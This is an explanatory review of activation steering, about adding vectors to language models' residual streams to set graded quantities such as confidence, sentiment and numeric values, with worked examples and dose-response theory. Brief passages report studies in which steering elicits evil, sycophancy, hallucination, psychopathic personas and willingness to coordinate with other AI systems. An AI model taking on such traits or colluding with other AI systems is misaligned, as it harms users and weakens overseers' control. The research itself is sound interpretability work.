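# Steering graded quantities such as confidence, urgency and risk tolerance in language models

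## What does it mean to steer a graded quantity, and how is it done?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by adding a list of numbers to its internal state as it processes text. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. People have used the technique to change what a model writes about, how often it refuses requests, how readily it agrees with the user and how confident its answers are.

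Some of those targets are close to yes-or-no matters, such as whether a text is about Paris. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, added a "Paris" direction to a model that was writing a neutral story, and the story shifted towards the Eiffel Tower while staying fluent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did much the same with weddings. At the best layer, the share of completions containing a wedding-related word rose from about 2% to more than 90%.

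A model can be nearly certain, fairly sure or guessing, and someone who wants to adjust its confidence usually has a level in mind. For example, they may want a medical assistant to decline to answer somewhat more often than it does now, though not every time. This requires reaching intermediate levels of confidence, and reaching the same level again on another day with a different question. Researchers therefore vary the size of the addition to the model's activations and plot the measured behaviour against it as a dose-response curve. An addition can take any weight, but Turner and colleagues noted that prompts have no comparable scale because a token is either in the prompt or not.

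### The residual stream and the basic operation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

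Since the layers themselves work by addition, a researcher can add something too. Write h for the residual stream at some chosen layer, and replace it as follows:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in the space of activations, and α is the steering strength, or dose. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction, and doubling α doubles the push. The later layers compute with the altered activations as if the earlier layers had produced them. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store high-level properties as directions.

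The formula doesn't specify at which tokens or layer to add the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added their vectors at every token after the user's prompt, while other researchers add theirs only at the last token. Middle layers tend to work best, but the best depth varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the most effective layer in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found it between layers 11 and 16 of 32 in three of them, and between layers 17 and 19 of 28 in the fourth, Qwen2.5.

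### Where the steering vector comes from

The steering vector is usually a difference of means. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. On two questions that the model answers with high confidence, the activations are (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). On two that it answers with low confidence, they are (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the low mean from the high one gives the steering vector v = (3, 0). The second number varies between questions for reasons unrelated to confidence, and averaging removes that variation. If a new question has activation h = (2, 3), adding v at a dose of 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), a dose of 1 moves it to (5, 3), and a dose of −1 moves it to (−1, 3).

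Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They measured its calibrated confidence in each option, which is the probability it gives that option, rescaled to match how often such answers are right. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the contrast would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They ranked these questions by the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, then took 25 from the high end and 25 from the low end, balanced so that no option number dominated either group. Average confidence was 0.64 in the high-gap group and 0.29 in the low-gap group. The steering vector was the difference between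 the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt.

On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. That is a large range for a vector made from 50 examples. However, a difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups, and because the ranking used the gap, the groups also differed in their confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The vector therefore mixes confidence in the answer with a tendency not to abstain, which was convenient in an experiment that measured abstention.

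Comparing only two groups of examples also discards the levels in between. If every example has a numeric score, a researcher can instead fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the activations h as w·h + b, then use the weights w as the steering vector. A simple model that predicts a quantity from activations in this way is called a probe. Wu and colleagues fitted such probes to the latitude and longitude of cities named in a prompt, and could predict the positions in every model they tried, up to 72 billion parameters. They did not use the probes for steering, and they warn that a model need not use a quantity just because a probe can predict it. Adding αw to h also raises the probe's output by α times the squared length of w, whatever the model then does, so a smooth rise in that output is no evidence that the behaviour rose with it.

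The other common source of v is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and a researcher who finds a feature that matches the property can use its direction as v. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) steered emotion and prose style this way, using autoencoders with 131,072 features. A variant called clamping sets the feature's activity to a fixed value instead of adding to what is already there. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) cite a demonstration of clamping on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

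The current form of the method dates from 2023, when Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They first reported state-of-the-art results on toxicity and sentiment, but withdrew that claim in a revised text, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, after stronger methods had appeared. Later that year Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise, and called the method contrastive activation addition (often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024). In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors and, according to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, automated the writing of the contrasting prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists evil, sycophancy and hallucination as the traits this line of research identified, and reports that adding a trait's vector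 elicits the bad behaviour and subtracting the vector suppresses it.

### Units of strength

A paper that reports "α = 10" has told the reader almost nothing. The push is α times the length of v, and steering vectors come in different lengths. The same push also matters more or less depending on how long the residual stream is at that point. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

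The norm of the residual stream varies a lot between layers of the same model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. The norm grew in a similar way in most of the models they checked, though it shrank in some. Growth can also be abrupt, as in one 2-billion-parameter model where *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. An added vector of length 15 would be 20% of the norm at layer 22 and 8% at layer 24.

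The differences between models can be larger still. Presa and de Oliveira scaled every feature direction to a length of one before multiplying it by the dose, yet their working doses ranged from 8 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B.

Poorly chosen units can produce a false discovery. Wu and colleagues first steered a range of Qwen3 models with raw vectors at a fixed α, and the effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as if the ability emerged with size. But the raw vector amounted to between 12% and 27% of the residual stream, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. When they normalized the push and chose the layer and dose on held-out concepts, steering still worked in every model and the trend was no longer significant. Units were only one cause, since correcting either the scoring of the effect or the choice of layer and dose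 was also enough to remove the trend.

The remedy is to state the dose as a share of the typical activation norm:

relative strength = (length of αv) / (typical length of h at that layer)

Raj defines the "typical" norm as the average over unsteered text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses the norm of each token's own activation at the moment of steering, and tests shares of it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Kumaran and colleagues set one unit at 3% of the norm and steered by up to two units in either direction, so the whole change in abstention came from steering by at most 6% of the norm.

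A share of the norm is an imperfect unit, partly because the norm is less stable in some models than in others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that it varies much more from input to input in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen, so a "typical" norm is a less precise yardstick in Gemma. A full unit may also be far too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers fear in a model that judges hazards in images, works at layers where the norm runs from about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. One whole norm would have been about seven times any contrast in the data. The paper instead uses the steering vector's own length as the unit, so α = 1 is the distance from the average of one class of examples to the average of the other. This suits graded quantities because the number refers to a difference that occurs in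 the data. Either unit makes doses comparable in size but not in effect, and Raj still had to choose the layer and dose separately for each model.

### Five tests of a usable control

A volume knob is useful because of several properties that people rarely separate, since a decent knob has all of them. With steering they come apart, and it helps to test for each on its own:

1. The effect is monotonic: a higher dose always moves the behaviour in the same direction.
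2. Equal steps of dose give equal steps of behaviour.
3. A given setting means the same level on new prompts.
4. Other behaviour stays as it was.
5. The usable range is wide enough, so that several distinct levels fit between the smallest dose that does anything and the onset of collapse, where the output turns repetitive, incoherent or unrelated to the prompt.

Published results often pass one of these tests and fail another. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. For willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, the scores were 0.20, 0.22 and 0.39. They rise monotonically, but the second increase is more than eight times the first. For sycophancy, the scores were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered the score. With only 50 test questions, the drop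 of 0.03 could be noise, although the same rise and fall appeared when the researchers added a system prompt encouraging sycophancy and when they added one discouraging it.

The effect of steering also depends on the form of the test. Raj found that steering strengths chosen on one set of multiple-choice questions had nearly the same average effect on a new set (0.125 and 0.124). In free-form writing, which another language model graded from 0 to 4, sycophancy rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal, however, rose from 2.25 under negative steering to 2.62 without steering, then fell to 2.51 under positive steering. Hallucination was 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 under steering in either direction.

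Even when a vector's average effect carries over to new prompts, its effect on individual prompts can vary a lot. Part of the reason is that adding a vector shifts the level of a quantity without setting it. In the toy example above, a dose of 1 takes a question from 2 to 5 on the confidence axis, but would take one already at 5 up to 8. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that contrastive activation addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the dose alone does not determine the result. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined 36 sets of behavioural questions and reports that effects vary between examples, some of which move the wrong way. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model also encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different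 personas, so a vector made with the standard assistant persona may work less well with others.

Raj's experiment is again the most informative on side effects and range, because it set an explicit limit on the damage a dose could do. It covered 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and allowed only doses that lowered scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a set number of percentage points. With a limit of one point, the best permitted dose was zero in 32 of the 56 cases. With a limit of three points, 55 cases had a usable dose, and 40 of those held up on fresh data for both the behaviour and the three tests. Even at these doses, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit did not cover, still fell by about 10 points on average, though this was measured on only 64 problems per model and the drop was statistically clear in just 14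 of the 56 cases.

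## Do models store amounts as positions along a line?

Steering a property by degrees makes sense only if a model's activations already represent how much of that property is present. Only the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis guarantees this, though people often assume the hypothesis does so in general. In the strong version, a direction encodes which property it is, and the distance along it encodes how much of the property there is. The weaker version says only that the property has a direction. If only the weaker version holds for confidence, "guessing" and "certain" could be two clusters with nothing meaningful between them, and pushing an activation halfway would not make the model fairly sure.

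In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah admitted that the 2022 definition that popularised the hypothesis had mixed two claims. The first is that every feature has a single dimension. The second is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity and that features combine by addition. Olah considers the second claim deeper, and it does not require a single dimension. For example, the days of the week could be arranged around a circle, with direction from the centre representing the day and distance representing its intensity.

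Braun treats this scaling property as an addition to having a direction. Confusingly, the literature mostly uses "strong" for the claim that all features are linear and "weak" for the claim that only some are, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2025, and found that many assume it to justify probes or steering. They also argue that evidence for one property, model and layer does not carry over to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* warns that even where a direction exists, the size of an activation does not always reflect the amount of the property in the input.

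### Moving a birth year

Numbers allow a direct test because researchers know how large the stored amount should be. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to read dates and coordinates from activations. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) introduced the idea of moving such an amount up and down a line, and asked whether changing the activations would change the model's answer.

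They asked Llama 2 13B when each of 1,000 well-known people from Wikidata was born. They recorded its answers and the residual stream at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the few directions in which activations vary most closely with the answers. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional space predicted the birth years with an R² of 0.91, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for and 1 is perfect. R² was at least 0.79 for death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation.

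For the steering test, they added each direction separately, at doses covering the range found in the data. Without steering, the model correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. The table shows its answers for Popper along the most orderly of the top six birth-year directions, and for the population of the German town of Zittau along the top population direction. The doses are rescaled so that 1 is the end of the range.

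| Dose | Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

Both series have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the dose, but this measures only the order of the answers, and the steps between them are very uneven. The answer for Popper's birth year stays at 1968 up to a dose of 0.7 and jumps to 2012 at 0.8, while the smallest upward step raises the answer for Zittau's population to that of a megacity. Heinzerling and Inui therefore called the representation monotonic but not linear. They suspect that the answers tend toward common numerals, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the world.

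Across 100 new examples per property, the average rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest of these to predict from the activations, yet one of the easiest to steer. Population was easier to predict than elevation but harder to steer.

Steering along these directions also changed properties other than the intended one. Steering birth year shifted answers about death year with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable because human lifespans are limited. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average effect on the intended property (0.65) was only slightly larger than on the others (0.53). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model has a general scale from small to large, which is converted to years or metres depending on context. If so, a vector made from high and low examples of one property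 might partly encode "more" in general.

### Even spacing, logarithms or digits

Later researchers agreed that models put numbers in order but disputed that the spacing is linear. Birth years are weak evidence about spacing, because a logarithmic scale is nearly straight between 1880 and 2012. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier reports of linear spacing came from narrow ranges like this one, so they used numbers close to successive powers of ten. They projected the activations of six models onto the line along which the activations varied most, then measured the factor by which the gap between one power of ten and the next changed. Each gap would be ten times the previous one on a linear scale and equal to it on a logarithmic scale. They found factors between 0.54 and 1.33, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or even more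 compressed. The numbers were almost perfectly in order in five of the six models.

The result depended on how they chose the line. When they used partial least squares to find the line that best predicted the numbers themselves, the factor ranged from 1.15 to 14.87, so some models looked much closer to even spacing. Partial least squares searches thousands of dimensions for a linear scale, so it can apparently find an approximate one.

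In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between whole activations without choosing a line. Weber's law, from the study of human perception, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. On a logarithmic scale, numbers that differ by the same proportion are equally far apart, so 10 is as far from 12 as 100 is from 120. For 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, differences in logarithm explained the distances with an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 at the best layers, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for ordinary differences. Linear spacing was not the best fit at any layer tested in Llama or Mistral.

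Cacioli suggests that these results are compatible with the linear view because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can still do well on it. The compression may come from the training data, because small numbers are far more common in text than large ones. The models' behaviour followed the law less reliably. Llama needed a difference of about 20% (with an uncertainty range of 4% to 36%) to tell two quantities apart, which is within the human range. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference.

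If the scale is logarithmic, a linear probe should predict a number's logarithm. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained such probes on several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On synthetic questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, the best probe for Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3%. On text from arXiv papers, the R² fell to 0.51 and the typical error rose to 19%. The near-perfect result depends heavily on the fixed wording of the prompts. Even within the synthetic data, a probe trained on one notation reached an R² of only 0.56 or 0.34 on the other. The models do store numbers along a line, but a steering vector fitted to one kind of prompt may work poorly on another.

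Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models instead store numbers as separate digits. When the right answer to a sum is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834, which suggests that its errors occur in individual digits rather than in the overall amount. They trained a probe for each digit position, with the values 0 to 9 arranged on a circle, and recovered all the digits of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B. Probes for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time.

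They also changed the stored digits. Flipping a number's position on the tens circle should turn 375 into 325. These flips gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half, while a linear push towards a specific number succeeded in under 1%. Not every model has these circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, where a probe identified the last digit with 84% accuracy, but not in one trained on three-digit numbers, where accuracy was 11%, about the same as chance.

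Digits also distort the number line. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) examined six models and found an extra gap wherever a number gains a digit. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step nearby, and the effect at 100 was larger still. There was no such gap at 15, or where temperatures pass from cold to hot. The gap therefore seems to come from how numbers are written, so a property like confidence, which has no digits, may well be unaffected.

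In Cacioli's Weber's law study, logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. The study did not test the effect of which digits a number contains, so it does not rule out Levy and Geva's circles. Levy and Geva also allow for several representations existing side by side. Most plausibly, models store approximate size along a compressed line and exact digits in separate codes. Pushing along the line can then make a number larger without controlling which number comes out. Equal steps along a logarithmic line would also multiply the quantity instead of adding to it, though the population in the Zittau example did not grow by equal ratios either.

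### Why reading a quantity differs from controlling it

A probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use, as Wu and colleagues warned, and steering works only on what later layers use. In the Weber's law study, Cacioli tested whether Llama uses the direction that best predicts a number's logarithm by pushing activations along it while the model compared two quantities. At layer 5, this changed the model's choices 4.07 times as much as random pushes did, though the effect was still small, about 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, the ratio was only 1.22. With 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the data perfectly, so the probe may not have found the one the model uses.

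The digit-boundary study found a sharper contrast between layers in the same model. A push along the direction separating one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence in its comparisons, measured as the gap between the two answers' scores, by 0.621 at layer 5 and by 0.018 at layer 16. At layer 8 it changed confidence in the opposite direction, so the same push can raise or lower confidence depending on the layer.

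Such results are unsurprising given the structure of a transformer. Attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, copies information about a number to the position where the model will write its answer. After that, the original can remain easy to read even though nothing depends on it any more. Levy and Geva therefore changed their digits at layer 3, before the information could move. Late layers might also use magnitude in a way that steering along a single line does not affect. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that models encode magnitude linearly but use a distinct subspace for each task.

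A model's activations can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while probes on their activations picked the larger number with more than 93% accuracy.

Even at the right layer, the best direction for reading may be useless for steering. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, went back to birth years in Llama 2 7B and showed how this happens. In a regression on n examples, the weight a probe gives to an independent direction of variation in the activations is

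weight = covariance with the quantity / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose the quantity has a variance of 1. Along one direction the activations have a variance of 4 and a covariance with the quantity of 1, so the weight is 0.25. Along another they hardly vary at all, with a variance of 0.0001, and their covariance is also 0.0001, about what chance produces in 8,000 examples. Its weight is 1, four times as large. The probe now points mainly along a direction that means nothing to the model. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.24 and 0.001, and the probe points the right way again.

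Emneby and colleagues then took the activation for a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its position along the probe's direction with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its answer should have moved to the 1980s. The unpenalised probe read birth years best, but intervening with it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe cut the error to 7.1, and a direction trained for its effect on the output cut it to 6.4. The reading scores came from the same examples used to fit the probes, which favours the unpenalised one. But the same pattern appeared in a toy model where the data covered every possible input, so overfitting to a sample cannot be the whole explanation.

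Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026) made a broader comparison, covering truthfulness and sentiment in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from a probe that corrects for variation within each class to the plain difference of means. They compared the directions at doses that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly.

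In the main experiments, the best probe was never the best steering direction. The directions tested ranged from the probe to the difference of means. Near the probe, a random positive example scored above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time. With the difference of means, this fell to between 60% and 89%, but steering worked best at or towards that end of the range. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. A good probe tilts away from directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, even if the classes also differ there. This helps it classify examples more accurately, but steering along it no longer follows the difference between the classes.

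The two studies are consistent, because as the penalty grows, the penalised probe's direction approaches that of the covariance between the activations and the quantity, which for a property with two labels is the difference-of-means direction. This supports using a difference of means or a well-penalised probe as the steering vector, and checking it by its effect on the output. Neither study shows that adding equal amounts of the better direction changes behaviour by equal amounts.

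### Sentiment: intensity or only polarity?

Unlike birth years, sentiment isn't written in digits and has no exact values, so it is more like the properties people usually want to steer. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using template film reviews with positive or negative adjectives. Five methods of finding the direction gave similar results.

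They then removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer of Pythia 2.8B while the model classified real film reviews. They had kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and it fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, because the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

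This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to tell positive from negative, but it doesn't show whether the direction also tracks intensity. The reviews had only two labels, and a model that stored only the sign would fail in the same way. In another test, Tigges and colleagues sorted words from ordinary web text by their position along the direction and had GPT-4 label samples as positive, neutral or negative. Positive words dominated one end and negative words the other, with a wide band of neutral words between them rather than a gradual change. Because there were only three labels, the test could not show whether "superb" lies further toward the positive end than "good".

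Their steering experiment comes closest to a test of intensity. They started from a glowing film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more negative while remaining mostly coherent, as the strong version predicts. But the experiment used a single example and no numerical scale. Human ratings of text steered at several strengths are a better test.

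Later studies of sentiment do not settle this question. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) again used two classes for polarity and added six named emotions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tone and intended audience also shape how people express sentiment, so one direction may not capture all of it.

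## What should happen as the dose rises?

Even if a model stored a property evenly along a line, equal doses would not change its behaviour by equal amounts, because the model produces probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The simplest theory of the dose-response curve follows from how the model computes these probabilities.

At the end of its computation, a model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. It then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, a step known as the softmax. Suppose only two answers matter, Yes and No. The log-odds of Yes are then the logit of Yes minus the logit of No. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so adding αv just before that sum changes the difference in proportion to α:

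log-odds at dose α = log-odds at dose 0 + kα

The constant k depends on how strongly v favours Yes over No. The formula is only an approximation for steering at a middle layer, because many more layers process the result before the model computes its logits.

In this example, a behaviour has a baseline probability of 10% and k is 1, so each unit of dose adds one unit of log-odds.

| Dose | Log-odds | Probability | Change from previous dose |
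|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% | |
| 1 | −1.2 | 23% | +13 points |
| 2 | −0.2 | 45% | +22 points |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69% | +24 points |
| 4 | 1.8 | 86% | +17 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 94% | +8 points |

The probability follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, as the dose rises. It increases with every unit of dose, but the third unit raises it almost three times as much as the fifth. The slope of the curve is k × p × (1 − p), which is about 25 times as steep at a probability of 50% as at 1%. One unit of dose would raise a probability of 1% to only 2.7%, but would raise 50% to 73%. This is one reason the same dose can affect two prompts differently.

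Unequal steps are manageable if the formula holds, because measuring the behaviour at two doses is enough to find the baseline and k. The dose for any target level is then the target log-odds minus the baseline log-odds, divided by k. In this example, reaching 50% takes a dose of 2.2 and reaching 90% takes 4.4. The formula is easy to check, because the measured log-odds should form a straight line when plotted against dose.

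### Steering and examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this idea and extended it to prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say each statement in five sets of 1,000. Each set matched a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The persona would say Yes to half the statements and No to the other half, so that a general tendency to say Yes would not be mistaken for the persona.

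The researchers varied the dose of a difference-of-means vector and the number of examples in the prompt. Each example showed the assistant answering a similar question the way the persona would. Models tend to continue such a pattern, which is called in-context learning.

Bigelow and colleagues describe both effects as changes in a belief, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the persona. In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds of a belief are the sum of its prior log-odds and the weight of the evidence. They treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior:

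log-odds = b + aα + γN^s

Here b is the starting point, N is the number of examples, a measures the strength of steering, and γ measures the strength of examples. The exponent s is below 1 because each example adds less than the one before.

For example, let b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before the persona's answer becomes as likely as the other one. At a dose of 1 it needs 9, at a dose of 2 it needs 4, and at a dose of −1 it needs 25. Steering can thus replace examples at a predictable rate. When the two answers are almost equally likely, a small change in the dose or the number of examples can change which one is more likely.

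The researchers fitted the four constants to average behaviour and tested them on doses they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. It was also 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. It was only 0.87 for a group of traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because with many examples the persona's answer is nearly certain at almost any dose. The number of examples at the crossover is harder to predict, since the curve is steepest there. The formula still predicted it well, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 in Qwen. But the formula describes averages over many questions and might not hold for a particular question.

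The formula also holds only for a limited range of doses. The S-curve appeared between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At larger doses the curve reversed, and the probability of the persona's answer settled at 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. Bigelow and colleagues restricted their main analysis to the range where the behaviour was monotonic, so the formula cannot predict where it will fail. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, phi-4-mini.

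### Many tokens competing

Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what steering does to a whole vocabulary, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. They made these assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept. For example, the concepts might be lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters.
- Each context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from only one concept.
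- A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after all others.
- The model has no attention or layers. It stores a freely adjustable vector for each context, and a single matrix converts this vector into logits.
- Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

The steering vector is again a difference of means, here between contexts with and without the target concept. Adding it at dose α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. The paper calls M the token's log-odds, but "score" is clearer because M compares one token across two sets of contexts. Tokens in the target concept have positive scores, and all others have scores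 of zero or below.

The following example steers a made-up vocabulary of four words towards joy. "Ecstatic" has a score of 2, "glad" 1, "table" 0 and "sad" −1.

| Dose | "glad" | "ecstatic" | "table" | "sad" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 | 26% | 7% | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 39% | 29% | 31% | 2% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 61% | 9% | 0.2% | 91% |
| 4 | 15% | 83% | 2% | under 0.1% | 98% |

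Although "glad" is a joyful word, its probability peaks at a dose of about 2 and then falls. A token gains probability only while its score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering keeps raising this average, so it eventually exceeds every score except the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of every token rises and then falls, except that tokens with the highest score only rise and those with the lowest only fall. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it. In the example, "table" peaks at about 0.4.

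This could help with graded quantities. If "probably" scores between "possibly" and "certainly", a middle dose may make it the most likely of the three. But at a large enough dose the model produces only the most extreme word, and a model that keeps repeating a word such as "ecstatic" has already begun to collapse.

The last column of the table follows an S-curve, and the theory gives one for any target concept. In the example, the log-odds rise by 1.4, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 with successive units of dose. The steps grow because "ecstatic" makes up more and more of the joyful total. The log-odds would form an exactly straight line only if all joyful words shared one score and all other words shared another, which is the special case the two-answer formula describes.

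The theory also covers the damage that steering does to the model's other predictions. Researchers measure this with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For small doses,

increase in loss ≈ ½Vα²

where V is the variance of the scores M among the tokens an unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. In the example, V is about 0.41. A dose of 0.1 raises the probability of a joyful word by 1.5 points and the loss by 0.002. A dose of 1 raises the probability by 22 points, 15 times as much, but raises the loss by 0.225, about 110 times as much.

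### Why normalisation flattens the curve

In this simplified model, the log-odds of the target concept would rise without limit. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the log-odds level off in real models. For each prompt, they used one answer that expressed the target concept and one that expressed its opposite, such as a glowing and a damning restaurant review. They measured the log-odds of the first answer against the second in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These rose linearly at small doses, then flattened. The 100% limit on probabilities cannot explain this, because log-odds have no ceiling.

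One cause is normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward step, and again before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by its length (and then rescales each entry by a fixed amount). The later computations therefore respond to the direction of h + αv, while its overall length has little influence on them. Suppose that h and v both have a length of 1 and are perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, h + αv has a length of √(1 + α²), so after normalisation the component along v is

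α / √(1 + α²)

and the component along the original activation is 1 / √(1 + α²).

| Dose | Component along v | Component along the original activation | Angle turned towards v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
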